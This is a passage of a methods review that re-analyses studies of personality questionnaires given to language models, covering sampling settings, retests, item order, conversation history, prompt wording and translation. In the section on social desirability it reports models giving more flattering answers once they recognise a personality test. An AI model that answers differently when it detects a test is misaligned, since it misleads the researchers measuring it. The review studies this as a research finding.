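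These drawbacks matter most to commercial providers. A researcher who runs an open model on a private machine can keep the batch size constant and avoid most of the problem. However, exact repetition would have made all 100 of GPT-4o's runs at temperature 0 identical, and nobody would have known that a rounding difference could reverse the result.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, considers silent model updates a greater threat to reproducibility at temperature 0 than rounding. A provider can change a model without changing its name, and a retest then measures a different model. Lin recommends requesting an exact version through the provider's API, because chat websites usually do not let users choose one and may add stored memories or custom instructions to the context. Ferreira and colleagues used dated versions of all three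 models, so an update is unlikely to explain their results.

Caching can cause the opposite error. If software stores a reply and returns it whenever the same prompt comes up, scores will look perfectly stable across retests. Lin found no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic did this with their models' replies but warns that a researcher's own software might. He suggests turning the cache off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off is better for a retest, since even a meaningless identifier changes the context and could change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

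### Retests of models and people

In *Personality testing of large language models*, the best-known retest of language models, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) gave seven models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4o period six questionnaires with 21 scales, including the BFI-2, the HEXACO-100 and the Short Dark Triad. The prompt told the models to pretend to be human. They tested each model twice, five days apart, with GPT-3 tested in December 2022 and the others in June 2024. They report no updates between the two dates, so the interval should not have mattered, and the study essentially compares two runs at default settings.

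Bodroža and colleagues' criterion for each scale was an ICC of at least 0.50 with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Llama 3 met it on 17 of the 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-3.5 on 14, GPT-4 on six and Gemini on five. The researchers conclude that the models' stability over time is limited and varies with the model and the questionnaire.

The team calculated the ICC over the items of each scale, not over respondents as is usual, because there was only one respondent at a time. This ICC measures how much of the variance in the answers lies between items rather than between the two occasions. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every item, there is almost no variance between items, and the ICC falls towards zero however stable the answers are.

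A one-point change in a single answer can move the ICC from 1 (perfect reliability) to 0 (none). Llama 3's score for altruism, a scale of four items, had a mean of 4.88 and an SD of 0.18, which correspond to scores of 5.00 on one occasion and 4.75 on the other. The simplest explanation is that seven of the model's eight answers were 5 and one was 4, which gives an ICC of exactly 0, the published value. GPT-3 scored 4.75 both times and had an ICC of 1.00, as it would if the same item received the 4 on both occasions.

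A trait score can even stay the same when its ICC is low. GPT-4's BFI-2 scores for negative emotionality and conscientiousness were identical on both dates, but both had an ICC of 0 because changes in the answers to individual items cancelled out. Agreeableness changed the most of its five BFI-2 scores, by about half a point, yet had the highest ICC. Llama 3's Machiavellianism score changed by 0.89 points, about one and a half times the SD among people, but easily met the criterion with an ICC of 0.94.

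The criterion therefore does not show which trait scores were stable, and some clearly were not. GPT-4's emotionality score on the HEXACO-100 differed by about 1.6 points between the two dates, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two runs per model are too few to tell whether a difference this large is rare or typical.

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a Chinese version of the BFI-2 to four models 100 times each and to 60 people twice, two weeks apart. The people's retest correlations ranged from 0.76 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. Wang and colleagues reported the variance of each trait score across runs for the models, and concluded that the models were much less stable than people.

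This conclusion does not follow, because the two measures are not comparable. Wang and colleagues state that the variance of an individual person was close to zero, but a retest correlation of 0.76 to 0.90 implies considerable variation. The SD of repeated scores from the same person is roughly S√(1 − r), where S is the SD of scores across people and r is the retest correlation. The table below applies this formula to Wang and colleagues' correlations, using the SDs of the human BFI-2 sample that Bodroža and colleagues cite. The models' figures are the square roots of the published variances, divided by 12 because Wang and colleagues summed the twelve items of each trait.

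| SD of repeated trait scores (scale from 1 to 5) | People (estimate) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | ChatGLM3-6B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

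By this estimate, three of the four models were steadier than people on every trait, and Llama 3.1 8B was about as steady as people. The human SDs come from a different population, so the first column is approximate, but GPT-4o would still be steadier than people on every trait unless those SDs were about 30% smaller. The comparison favours the models in one respect, because the people had two weeks of ordinary life between tests, while the models received the same prompt each time.

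Wang and colleagues also say that they kept the random seeds fixed. If each run had started from the same seed, the runs should have been almost identical, and rounding alone is unlikely to explain SDs of up to 0.29. They may have set the seed only once, at the start, which would have given every run different draws, or the seed may have had no effect on some of the models.

Retests from 2026 generally find high reliability for whole scales. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of how situations affect personality scores, also measured stability without any added situation. In that baseline condition, the ICC for a single assessment ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.96 for Gemini, and the ICC for the average of several assessments exceeded 0.91 for every system. Because each system has its own ICC, the calculation must compare something within a system, such as traits or items. A low value could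 therefore partly reflect a flat profile, as it did for Llama 3's altruism score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports run-to-run correlations of at least 0.965 across 25 models for a questionnaire written specially for language models.

Single answers are much less dependable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) collected answers from 50 models to a large set of questionnaires in which three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of the 139 valid pairs and correlated at 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. The models' average answers to these items in one questionnaire correlated at 0.915 with their averages in the other. People show a similar gap between single items and whole traits, as in the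 HEXACO-100 retest by Henry and colleagues.

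## Question order, earlier answers and earlier conversation

When a model takes a whole questionnaire in one conversation, each answer depends on everything before it. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) writes this as r_t = f(q_t, H_{t−1}), where q_t is item number t, r_t is the answer to it and H_{t−1} is the history of all earlier items and answers. Changing the order gives almost every item a different history, so the answers can change even under greedy decoding.

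Suppose that "is reserved" is a near-tied item, with a raw score of 4 for the token "4" and 3.9 for "2". Suppose also that a high answer to "is outgoing, sociable" earlier in the conversation adds 0.2 to the raw score of "2". If the model always gives that high answer, greedy decoding returns a 2 for "is reserved" when "is outgoing, sociable" comes first and a 4 when it comes later. Both orders are equally likely when the items are shuffled, so the answers to "is reserved" average 3 with an SD of 1. The same 0.2 would not change the answer to an item whose leading token is well ahead.

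A 44-item questionnaire has about 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ possible orders, so researchers can only try a random sample.

### Scores under 250 question orders

Tosato and colleagues tested the 250 random item orders as part of a larger study, PERSIST, which covered the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad (71 items in all). They also tested 100 rewordings of each item, several personas, and versions with and without conversation history or written reasoning.

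The abstract describes 25 models, all open, but the methods section lists 29, including two closed Claude models. According to the methods section, the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models were used only in the reasoning tests. That leaves 23 for everything else, which also fits the published correlations and p-values.

The main results concern the item-level SD:

| Comparison | Effect on item-level SD |
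|---|---|
| Larger models against smaller ones | Lower |
| With history against without, 19 models below 50 billion parameters | Higher |
| With history against without, 4 larger models | Lower |
| Rewording against reordering, 19 smaller models | No significant difference |
| Rewording against reordering, 4 larger models | Higher |
| With reasoning against without | Mostly higher |
| Items adapted to language models against original items | No significant difference |
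| Buddhist monk or teacher persona against plain assistant | Lower |
| Antisocial persona against plain assistant | No significant difference |
| Schizophrenia persona against plain assistant | Higher |

Larger models were steadier, but Tosato and colleagues report SDs above 0.3 even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. Only one of the 23 models in the main tests, Llama 3.1 405B, is that large. They also found that larger models gave more extreme scores, such as higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. An answer already at 5 cannot go any higher, so a ceiling effect may explain part of the larger models' greater stability.

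For the four larger models, Tosato and colleagues used a signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with four data points. They report p-values below 0.01 for rewording and below 0.001 for history, so they must have treated individual items as separate data points. The results are therefore good evidence about the four models tested (Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B) but weak evidence about other large models. The correlation across all 23 models between a model's size and the change in its SD when history was included, −0.51 (p = 0.013), is better evidence that size has an influence.

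The persona results are also weaker than the abstract implies. Only the schizophrenia persona varied significantly more than the plain assistant. The antisocial persona, which is closer to what safety researchers usually mean by misaligned, did not (p = 0.26). The abstract nevertheless states that misaligned personas varied significantly more, and the paper suggests that inconsistency could be a marker of misalignment.

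Adapting the items to language models did not significantly change the SD, so items that make no sense for a computer program cannot be the only source of the variation.

### Why reasoning can add variation

Reasoning mostly raised the SD and mostly lowered the perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about single tokens. Tosato and colleagues define perplexity as exp(−log p), or 1/p, where p is the probability of the response. An answer with a probability of 100% has a perplexity of 1, and one with a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. They call the combination of higher SD and lower perplexity paradoxical, because the models seemed more certain of each answer but answered less consistently.

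The fall in perplexity is easier to explain. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning gives the tokens "2" and "4" a probability of 50% each. Its perplexity is 2, and its answers have an SD of 1. With reasoning, the same model might write an argument for 4 in half of the runs and for 2 in the other half. Once the argument is in the context, the final digit is nearly certain, so the perplexity drops to about 1 while the SD stays at 1. If the perplexity is computed only on the final digit, it doesn't include the uncertainty about which argument the model will write.

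This does not explain why the SD rose. One possible reason is that the reasoning tests ran at a temperature of 0.6, which suppresses unlikely digits when the model answers directly. In the worked item from the section on temperature, this setting raises the probability of "4" from 64% to 81%. When the model reasons at length, it samples many more tokens, and any of them could lead to a different conclusion. The SDs of the GPT-OSS models increased with reasoning effort, which fits this explanation.

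The reasoning tests also shuffled the items, so their SDs reflect both item order and sampling. The two Claude models had only 70 runs each. They have no perplexity figures because their token probabilities were unavailable.

### What an SD of 0.3 means for a trait score

An item-level SD of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 can result from fairly small changes. For example, an item that gets a 4 in 90% of question orders and a 5 in the other 10% has an SD of 0.3.

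The effect on a trait score depends on whether the items vary together. Agreeableness in the BFI-44 and each trait in the Short Dark Triad have nine items. The table below applies the formula from the section on random seeds to nine items with an SD of 0.3 each. It compares the results with an SD of 0.72 for agreeableness among people, which *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* takes from an earlier survey.

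| Average correlation between items across runs (after flipping) | Trait-level SD | Share of the SD among people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 31% |
| 1 (all items move together) | 0.30 | 42% |

Tosato and colleagues plot the spread of trait scores as error bars, but their text and significance tests rely on the item-level SD. The figure of 0.3 alone is not enough to tell which row applies. Answers given in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, and Ferreira and colleagues' GPT-4o scores imply a correlation of about 0.7 between answers on one scale.

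Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". They compare the models' average scores with human norms, but not the models' variability with that of people who retake a test. In the HEXACO-100 retest by Henry and colleagues, the median retest correlation of a single item was .65. If people's answers to a typical item have an SD of about 1 point, one person's repeated answers have an SD of about 1 × √(1 − 0.65), or 0.59, which is about twice the 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues treat as a sign of instability.

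The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who were retested after about two weeks, while the models received the same items in a different order. The figure of 0.3 may also not be typical of the models, since the paper gives it as a level that even the largest ones exceeded. Still, the figure does not show that models are less consistent than people.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* measured trait-level SDs directly by giving the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each. The SDs ranged from 0.11 to 0.20 for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 0.25 to 0.39 for GPT-4o and from 0.16 to 0.37 for GPT-5, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people. GPT-4o's SD for agreeableness was 0.32. That score averages nine answers, and if they had been independent, each item would have needed an SD of 0.96, so the answers were probably linked.

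### When earlier answers make later ones steadier

Including earlier answers might be expected to spread errors from item to item, and this is roughly what happened in the smaller models tested in PERSIST. The paper doesn't give the average increase in SD, but its plot of the changes extends from −0.2 to 0.8 points, so some increases were probably large.

Sandhan and colleagues found the opposite in most of their models. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, either with each item in its own conversation or with all earlier items and answers in the context. They then varied the temperature, the wording of the answer options, the order of the options, the instructions and the wording of the items. Each of these had three variants, and the temperature was 0 unless it was the thing being varied. One of their measures was the percentage of items that got the same score in all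 three runs. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| What varied between the three runs | Same score, separate items | Same score, with history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 97% |
| Temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5) | 64% | 71% |
| Wording of the answer options | 45% | 63% |
| Order of the answer options | 30% | 52% |
| Instructions | 35% | 41% |
| Wording of the items | 53% | 66% |

Agreement rose with history in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and varied factor, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. Some changes were very large. With history, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement rose from 45% to 91% when the order of the options varied, but fell from 53% to 33% when the instructions varied. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounts for three of the eight decreases, which is compatible with PERSIST's results for small models.

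Sandhan and colleagues attribute the improvement to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They tested this by keeping only the most recent item-answer pairs in GPT-3.5-Turbo's context. The more pairs they kept, the closer its answers were to those it gave with the full history.

A model can also become more consistent by copying its earlier answers. To measure this effect, Sandhan and colleagues replaced all earlier answers in the history with option C, the neutral one. The models normally chose C two or three times in 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

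Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the two GPT models still relied on their intrinsic personality. The test shows that these models copied less, but a model could do that without having a personality. Their most likely answers might have been so much more probable than the alternatives that the false history could not change them. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the result means that agreement between runs with history may partly reflect copying.

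Copying would also make item order matter more. Sandhan and colleagues compared a random order, an order grouped by trait and an order that cycled through the five traits. The GPT models' profiles hardly changed, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Copying would produce this pattern, because grouping puts the first answer for a trait directly before the other items for that trait. People are less sensitive to item order, according to a study by Schell and Oswald that Sandhan and colleagues cite.

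History can change the scores as well as make them more consistent. The two GPT models had the largest differences between their profiles with and without history, although they were less affected by the false answers. A researcher could therefore get two consistent but different extraversion scores from the same model, one with history and one without.

To find out which profile is more representative, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose traits people had rated. Including the conversation history reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Choosing answers at random gave an error of 8.21, so neither format came close to the human ratings. The test also measures how well a model plays someone else, which may not show which format better describes the model without a role.

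Consistency did not improve in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Sandhan and colleagues tested separately. History reduced the full-size model's agreement between runs from 64% to 14%. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the model overanalysed simple items, sometimes to match its earlier answers and sometimes to infer what the user expected. Results from models that answer directly may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

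### More items in the prompt, more desirable scores

The number of items in a prompt can change a trait score by much more than their order. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. They varied the batch size and repeated each test 30 times. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

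| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction that most people consider desirable, by an average of 0.82 points. This shift is nearly three times the trait-level SD of 0.3 in the worst case above. Repeating the test with the same batch size would not reveal it. Salecha and colleagues found high internal consistency within their tests, with Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for each trait.

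The other models' scores moved in the same direction. Between 1 and 10 items per prompt, the average change was 0.98 human SDs for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2, compared with 1.06 for GPT-4. The effect remained when the researchers paraphrased the items, shuffled them or varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2.

Salecha and colleagues argue that the models recognise a personality test and then give more flattering answers. When shown five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5, whose answers changed less, did so only 45% of the time. However, identifying a test when asked does not prove that recognition affects the answers.

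A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4 one item at a time but told it in the prompt that the item came from a Big Five personality survey. The scores moved about as far as they did with five items per prompt. Because each prompt contained only one item, neither earlier answers nor a longer list can explain this change.

A tendency to agree with everything does not explain the results well either, because GPT-4's scores changed just as much when all items were positively keyed. When all items were reverse-keyed, the average change fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points, so the wording mattered, but an effect remained.

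The results also fit a simpler explanation, that answers become less neutral when the prompt contains more information. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's scores were all within 0.64 points of the midpoint. With more items per prompt, they moved further in the direction they already leaned, except for extraversion, which started exactly at the midpoint (3.00). The label "Big Five personality survey" might have the same effect by making ambiguous items clearer. Asking models to make a bad impression could help separate the two explanations, because clearer items and a bias toward favorable answers would then push the answers in different directions.

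### Later tests of the same effect

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, repeated the comparison with four health questionnaires. Four OpenAI models answered as "a random member of the public". Each prompt contained either one item or the whole questionnaire, and each condition had 100 runs. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the scores were significantly more desirable when all items appeared together. For example, GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell from 15.8 to 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 21.

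Both exceptions involved the questionnaire on alcohol use. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and giving GPT-4o mini all the items raised its score from 2.5 to 5.2, which indicates more drinking. O'Malley acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of a longer prompt, such as a more clinical style of answering.

Another possible explanation is that the full list helped the models imitate an ordinary member of the public. In all 14 cases, the score from the whole questionnaire was closer to the published average for the general population than the score from separate items was. Population averages for the anxiety questionnaire are about 3, so the whole-questionnaire score of 7.7 is more realistic for a random person than the separate-item score of 15.8. O'Malley uses the averages only as a rough guide, because the people sampled differ from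 the role in the prompt, but a move towards them describes these results at least as well as a move towards desirable answers.

Not all models give healthier answers when they receive the whole questionnaire at once. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients and then gave them clinical and personality tests. With extended thinking, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire when it received one item at a time and 0 when it received the whole list. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose from 15 to 19. Both models often identified the tests, so recognition alone does not determine whether scores rise or fall. The paper lists only one score for each condition, so readers cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary variation between runs.

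One way to reduce the problem is to have the model choose between statements that are about equally desirable, as in the Big Five questionnaire proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026). A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), describes similar results for personal values. Models avoided reporting less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but their responses to indirect prompts revealed them.

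### Conversation before the test

A conversation before the test can affect the score. Khadangi and colleagues varied how the researcher, acting as a therapist, treated the model. When the therapist was warm, 80% of sessions produced an anxiety score that would count as moderate or severe in a person. The figure was 96% when the therapist used a style based on cognitive therapy, and zero when the therapist was neutral or kept firm boundaries. These sessions presented the items one at a time, so seeing the whole list cannot explain the difference.

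The researchers also removed the conversation history to see if the models would stop describing their training as a source of shame or conflict. The frequency of these themes hardly changed (standardised difference 0.13, 95% CI −0.15 to 0.41). The interval is compatible with a modest effect, and the measure covers themes in open answers, not test scores. Still, the result suggests that the instructions and the current question can be enough to produce such answers.

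Emotional text can have a similar effect without a therapist. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, but not to its original level. According to the University of Zurich, it is not yet known whether the findings apply to other models and languages, or what happens in longer conversations.

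These results do not show that trait scores are equally easy to change. State anxiety is how anxious someone feels at the moment, so a person's score should also rise after a disturbing story. A trait questionnaire measures how someone usually is, and a useful one should be much less affected by what happened in the last few minutes. Khadangi and colleagues found that the personality type of some models depended on the test conditions. Gemini, for example, came out as either INFJ-T or INTJ-T on a popular test that sorts people into types. But a type can change when a score near the cut-off moves slightly, so we can't tell from this how far the underlying scores moved.

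To measure how a conversation affects trait scores, researchers must separate its effect from that of earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues describe a study of personal values by Kovač and others that did this by asking each question independently, after the same simulated conversation. Any change in the score must then come from the conversation or from random draws. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) uses a survey that begins with a writing task, then asks about current feelings, such as gratitude, and opinions on an unrelated subject, the effects of tariffs. A personality study could do the same with trait items to see if a change in reported mood carries over to them. It would also need a neutral text of the same length as a control, because a longer context could change the answers whatever its emotional content.

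## Wording, answer options and language

People rating a statement usually give the same answer whether the options are labelled with numbers or letters, and whichever end of the scale comes first. A language model answers with a token such as "4" or "D", and that token's raw score depends on everything the model learned about that token in training. Some letters and digits may be more common than others after a list of options, the first option may be more likely regardless of its content, and high numbers often indicate good ratings.

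The wording of the instruction may also affect the model's answers. One prompt might ask how accurately a statement describes the model, and another how much a person is "like" the model. A chat model that has learned to point out that it is not a person may agree less readily when given the second prompt.

The worked item from the section on temperature, with a small change, shows how such associations move a score. Suppose its raw scores (0, 1, 2, 4 and 3, from strong disagreement to strong agreement) reflect only what the answers mean, and the model adds 2 to whichever answer is listed first. If strong disagreement is first, the greedy answer is 4 and the mean at T = 1 is 3.84. If strong agreement is first, the greedy answer is 5 and the mean is 4.62. Averaging the two means gives 4.23, which is still 0.18 higher than the mean would be without the bonus (4.05).

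Reverse-keyed items cancel only part of such biases, which can be large. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites a study in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, could alter more than 70% of a model's answers.

### Three prompts for one questionnaire

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) took three prompts that other researchers had used and changed only their scales, giving each five points. One had lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Another, from Miotto and colleagues' study of GPT-3, had numbered options from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The third asked only for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The team also reversed the scale in each prompt.

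They gave a Big Five questionnaire with 60 items per trait to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, at a temperature of 0.01. ChatGPT's published scores were:

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
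| Numbered, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Number only | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Number only, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

For each trait, Gupta and colleagues compared the 60 item scores under one prompt with the 60 under another, testing whether one set tended to be higher. The difference was statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT, 19 for Llama 2 70B, 26 for the 13B model and 24 for the 7B model. They concluded from these results that the questionnaires are unreliable for language models and recommended against using them.

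Half of these comparisons were meant to test option order, but according to the paper's description of the statistics, they compared the three reversed prompts with one another instead of each prompt with its own reversal. A fuller set of tests for ChatGPT included the direct comparisons, and almost all pairs of prompts differed.

The scores look odd. All five traits rise and fall together, so with the lettered prompt ChatGPT scores very high on extraversion and conscientiousness but also on neuroticism. With the lettered options reversed, its extraversion score had an SD of only 0.13 across items, which means 59 scores of 4 and one of 5. Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. The questionnaire contains reverse-keyed items, but the paper never mentions reverse-scoring them. The most likely explanation is that the published scores are averages calculated without reverse-scoring,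 and that the models sometimes chose the same option almost regardless of the statement.

If so, the table shows that the answers depended on the prompt, but not how far the trait scores would have moved after flipping. The conclusion would still have support, though for a somewhat different reason. A model's answers don't describe a consistent character if it agrees moderately with both "Love to help others" and "Use others for my own ends".

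With the number-only prompt, ChatGPT's openness score was 2.57 when 1 meant agreement and 3.60 when 5 did. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they converted these scores to a common direction. If they didn't, both scores indicate mild agreement, and reversing the scale hardly mattered (2.57 corresponds to 3.43 on the reversed scale). If they did, ChatGPT must have written numbers averaging 3.43 and 3.60, almost the same whichever end meant agreement.

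### 2,500 versions of the Big Five Inventory

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They created 2,500 settings by combining five instructions (including Gupta and colleagues' three), five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B each took the BFI-44 once in every setting, at temperature 0. Each prompt contained 17 to 27 items in random order.

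They assessed reliability by whether the scores cluster. They used an algorithm called DBSCAN, which here counts a result as an outlier if it lies too far from any dense group of at least 20 results. Only 3.1% of GPT-3.5's results were outliers. The SD of its trait scores across settings was also much smaller than the SD among people on every trait. They judged the questionnaire sufficiently reliable.

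The study also compared the settings that shared one feature, such as a particular instruction, with all the others. From these differences, one can work out how far apart the two most different variants were for GPT-3.5, averaged over everything else:

| What varied | Largest difference between two variants | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the items | 0.44 | Extraversion |
| Language | 0.22 | Neuroticism |
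| Instruction | 0.21 | Openness |
| Option labels | 0.18 | Extraversion |
| Option order | 0.16 | Conscientiousness |

The paraphrases had the largest effect, although GPT-4-Turbo had written them to keep the meaning and the researchers had checked them. The difference of 0.44 is about half the standard deviation of extraversion among people. Listing agreement first raised openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and lowered neuroticism. A simple tendency to agree does not explain this, because it would move all five trait scores in the same direction.

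For extraversion, the five features considered separately account for only about a fifth of GPT-3.5's variance across settings. The rest comes from particular combinations of features and from the random item order and number of items per prompt. Huang and colleagues report that nearly all of the 77 outliers had numbers as labels, agreement first, and Arabic or Chinese text. Only 50 settings have all three features, so this can't be exactly right, but it points to a plausible problem. In these settings the number 1 means strong agreement, although higher numbers usually mean more of something, and the model may misread the scale more easily in some languages.

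### How both studies can be right

With enough data, a significance test will detect even a tiny difference. With 60 items per prompt and an SD of 0.5 across items, Gupta and colleagues could detect a shift of about 0.18 points. Huang and colleagues had far more data, so they could detect a shift of about 0.04 points in most of their instruction comparisons. By my count of their published p-values, about 89 of the 135 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, but only seven differences exceeded 0.15 points. The same results would therefore fail one study's criterion and pass the other's.

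The shifts also differ greatly in size, so the choice of criterion does not explain everything. ChatGPT's openness score differed by 1.16 points between the lettered and the numbered prompt in Gupta and colleagues' study, but the same two instructions produced a difference of only 0.21 points in Huang and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Unflipped answers could account for part of this gap. Another likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues put a single item in each prompt, while Huang and colleagues put in about 22. In Sandhan and colleagues' experiments, models that could see earlier items and answers changed fewer of their answers when the option order changed.

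Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They say that Gupta and colleagues used the most common of 5 or 10 sampled answers instead of the average. But Gupta and colleagues mention that procedure only as an alternative to their near-greedy decoding, and Huang and colleagues also used greedy decoding.

A low outlier rate in DBSCAN clustering doesn't show that a model has a single profile, because the model's scores can form several separate clusters. The paper counts GPT-4-Turbo, which had only 5.6% outliers, among the stable models, but the model's SDs across settings ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. On openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, they were larger than the SD of about 0.7 among people.

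Reading the answer scale backwards in a few settings could produce much of this spread for some traits. If GPT-4-Turbo had done so in 5.6% of settings and otherwise answered identically, its SD would be 0.78 for conscientiousness and 0.79 for neuroticism, close to the observed 0.80 and 0.72. The same assumption gives SDs of only 0.40 for openness and 0.30 for extraversion, compared with the observed 0.87 and 0.82, so something else must have contributed to the spread in those two traits.

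### Scenarios instead of self-ratings

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tried to reduce these effects with a new test, TRAIT. They had GPT-4 expand the 71 items of the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then turned each into five everyday situations, which gave 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In one question based on "I'm outgoing and sociable", someone who walks to clear their mind finds the walks less peaceful when they invite friends. Two of the four suggested answers fit a person high in extraversion, and the other two fit a person low in it.

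Lee and colleagues measured sensitivity as the percentage of answers that changed when they altered the option order, the instruction or the wording of the question. The figures are averages over eight models, GPT-3.5 and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Option order | Instruction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 62.0% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Yes-or-no Big Five test | 36.7% | 27.2% | 27.1% |
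| TRAIT, Big Five | 33.5% | 31.6% | 24.5% |
| Short Dark Triad | 66.5% | 54.7% | 27.3% |
| TRAIT, dark traits | 28.2% | 28.1% | 16.8% |

TRAIT roughly halved the sensitivity to option order, but a third of the Big Five answers still changed when the options were reordered. It was no less sensitive to paraphrasing than the BFI-44.

The number of options may explain part of the improvement. Two random answers differ 80% of the time on a five-point scale but only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The yes-or-no test in the table uses ordinary self-ratings without scenarios, yet option order affected it almost as little as it affected TRAIT. TRAIT has four options, so two random answers differ 75% of the time, or 50% if only a switch between high and low answers counts as a change.

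Lee and colleagues calculated the scores by averaging token probabilities across two arrangements of the answer options, which should further reduce position effects. Answers also varied with the situation. For more than half of the extraversion and agreeableness descriptions, models gave the "high" answer in two or three of the five situations and the "low" answer in the others.

### The same test in six languages

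Translation changes every token of an item at once. Ferreira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the EPQR-A in six languages, with 100 runs per language at a temperature of 1. The instructions stayed in English because the model followed the answer format better that way. On the scale from 0 to 6, the mean scores were:

| Scale | Spanish | English | Slovak | Portuguese | Hebrew | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
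| Extraversion | 3.60 | 3.11 | 4.43 | 4.18 | 3.12 | 3.81 |
| Neuroticism | 2.74 | 3.06 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.70 | 1.19 |
| Psychoticism | 1.35 | 0.97 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Lie | 2.03 | 4.80 | 5.44 | 5.54 | 5.22 | 5.54 |

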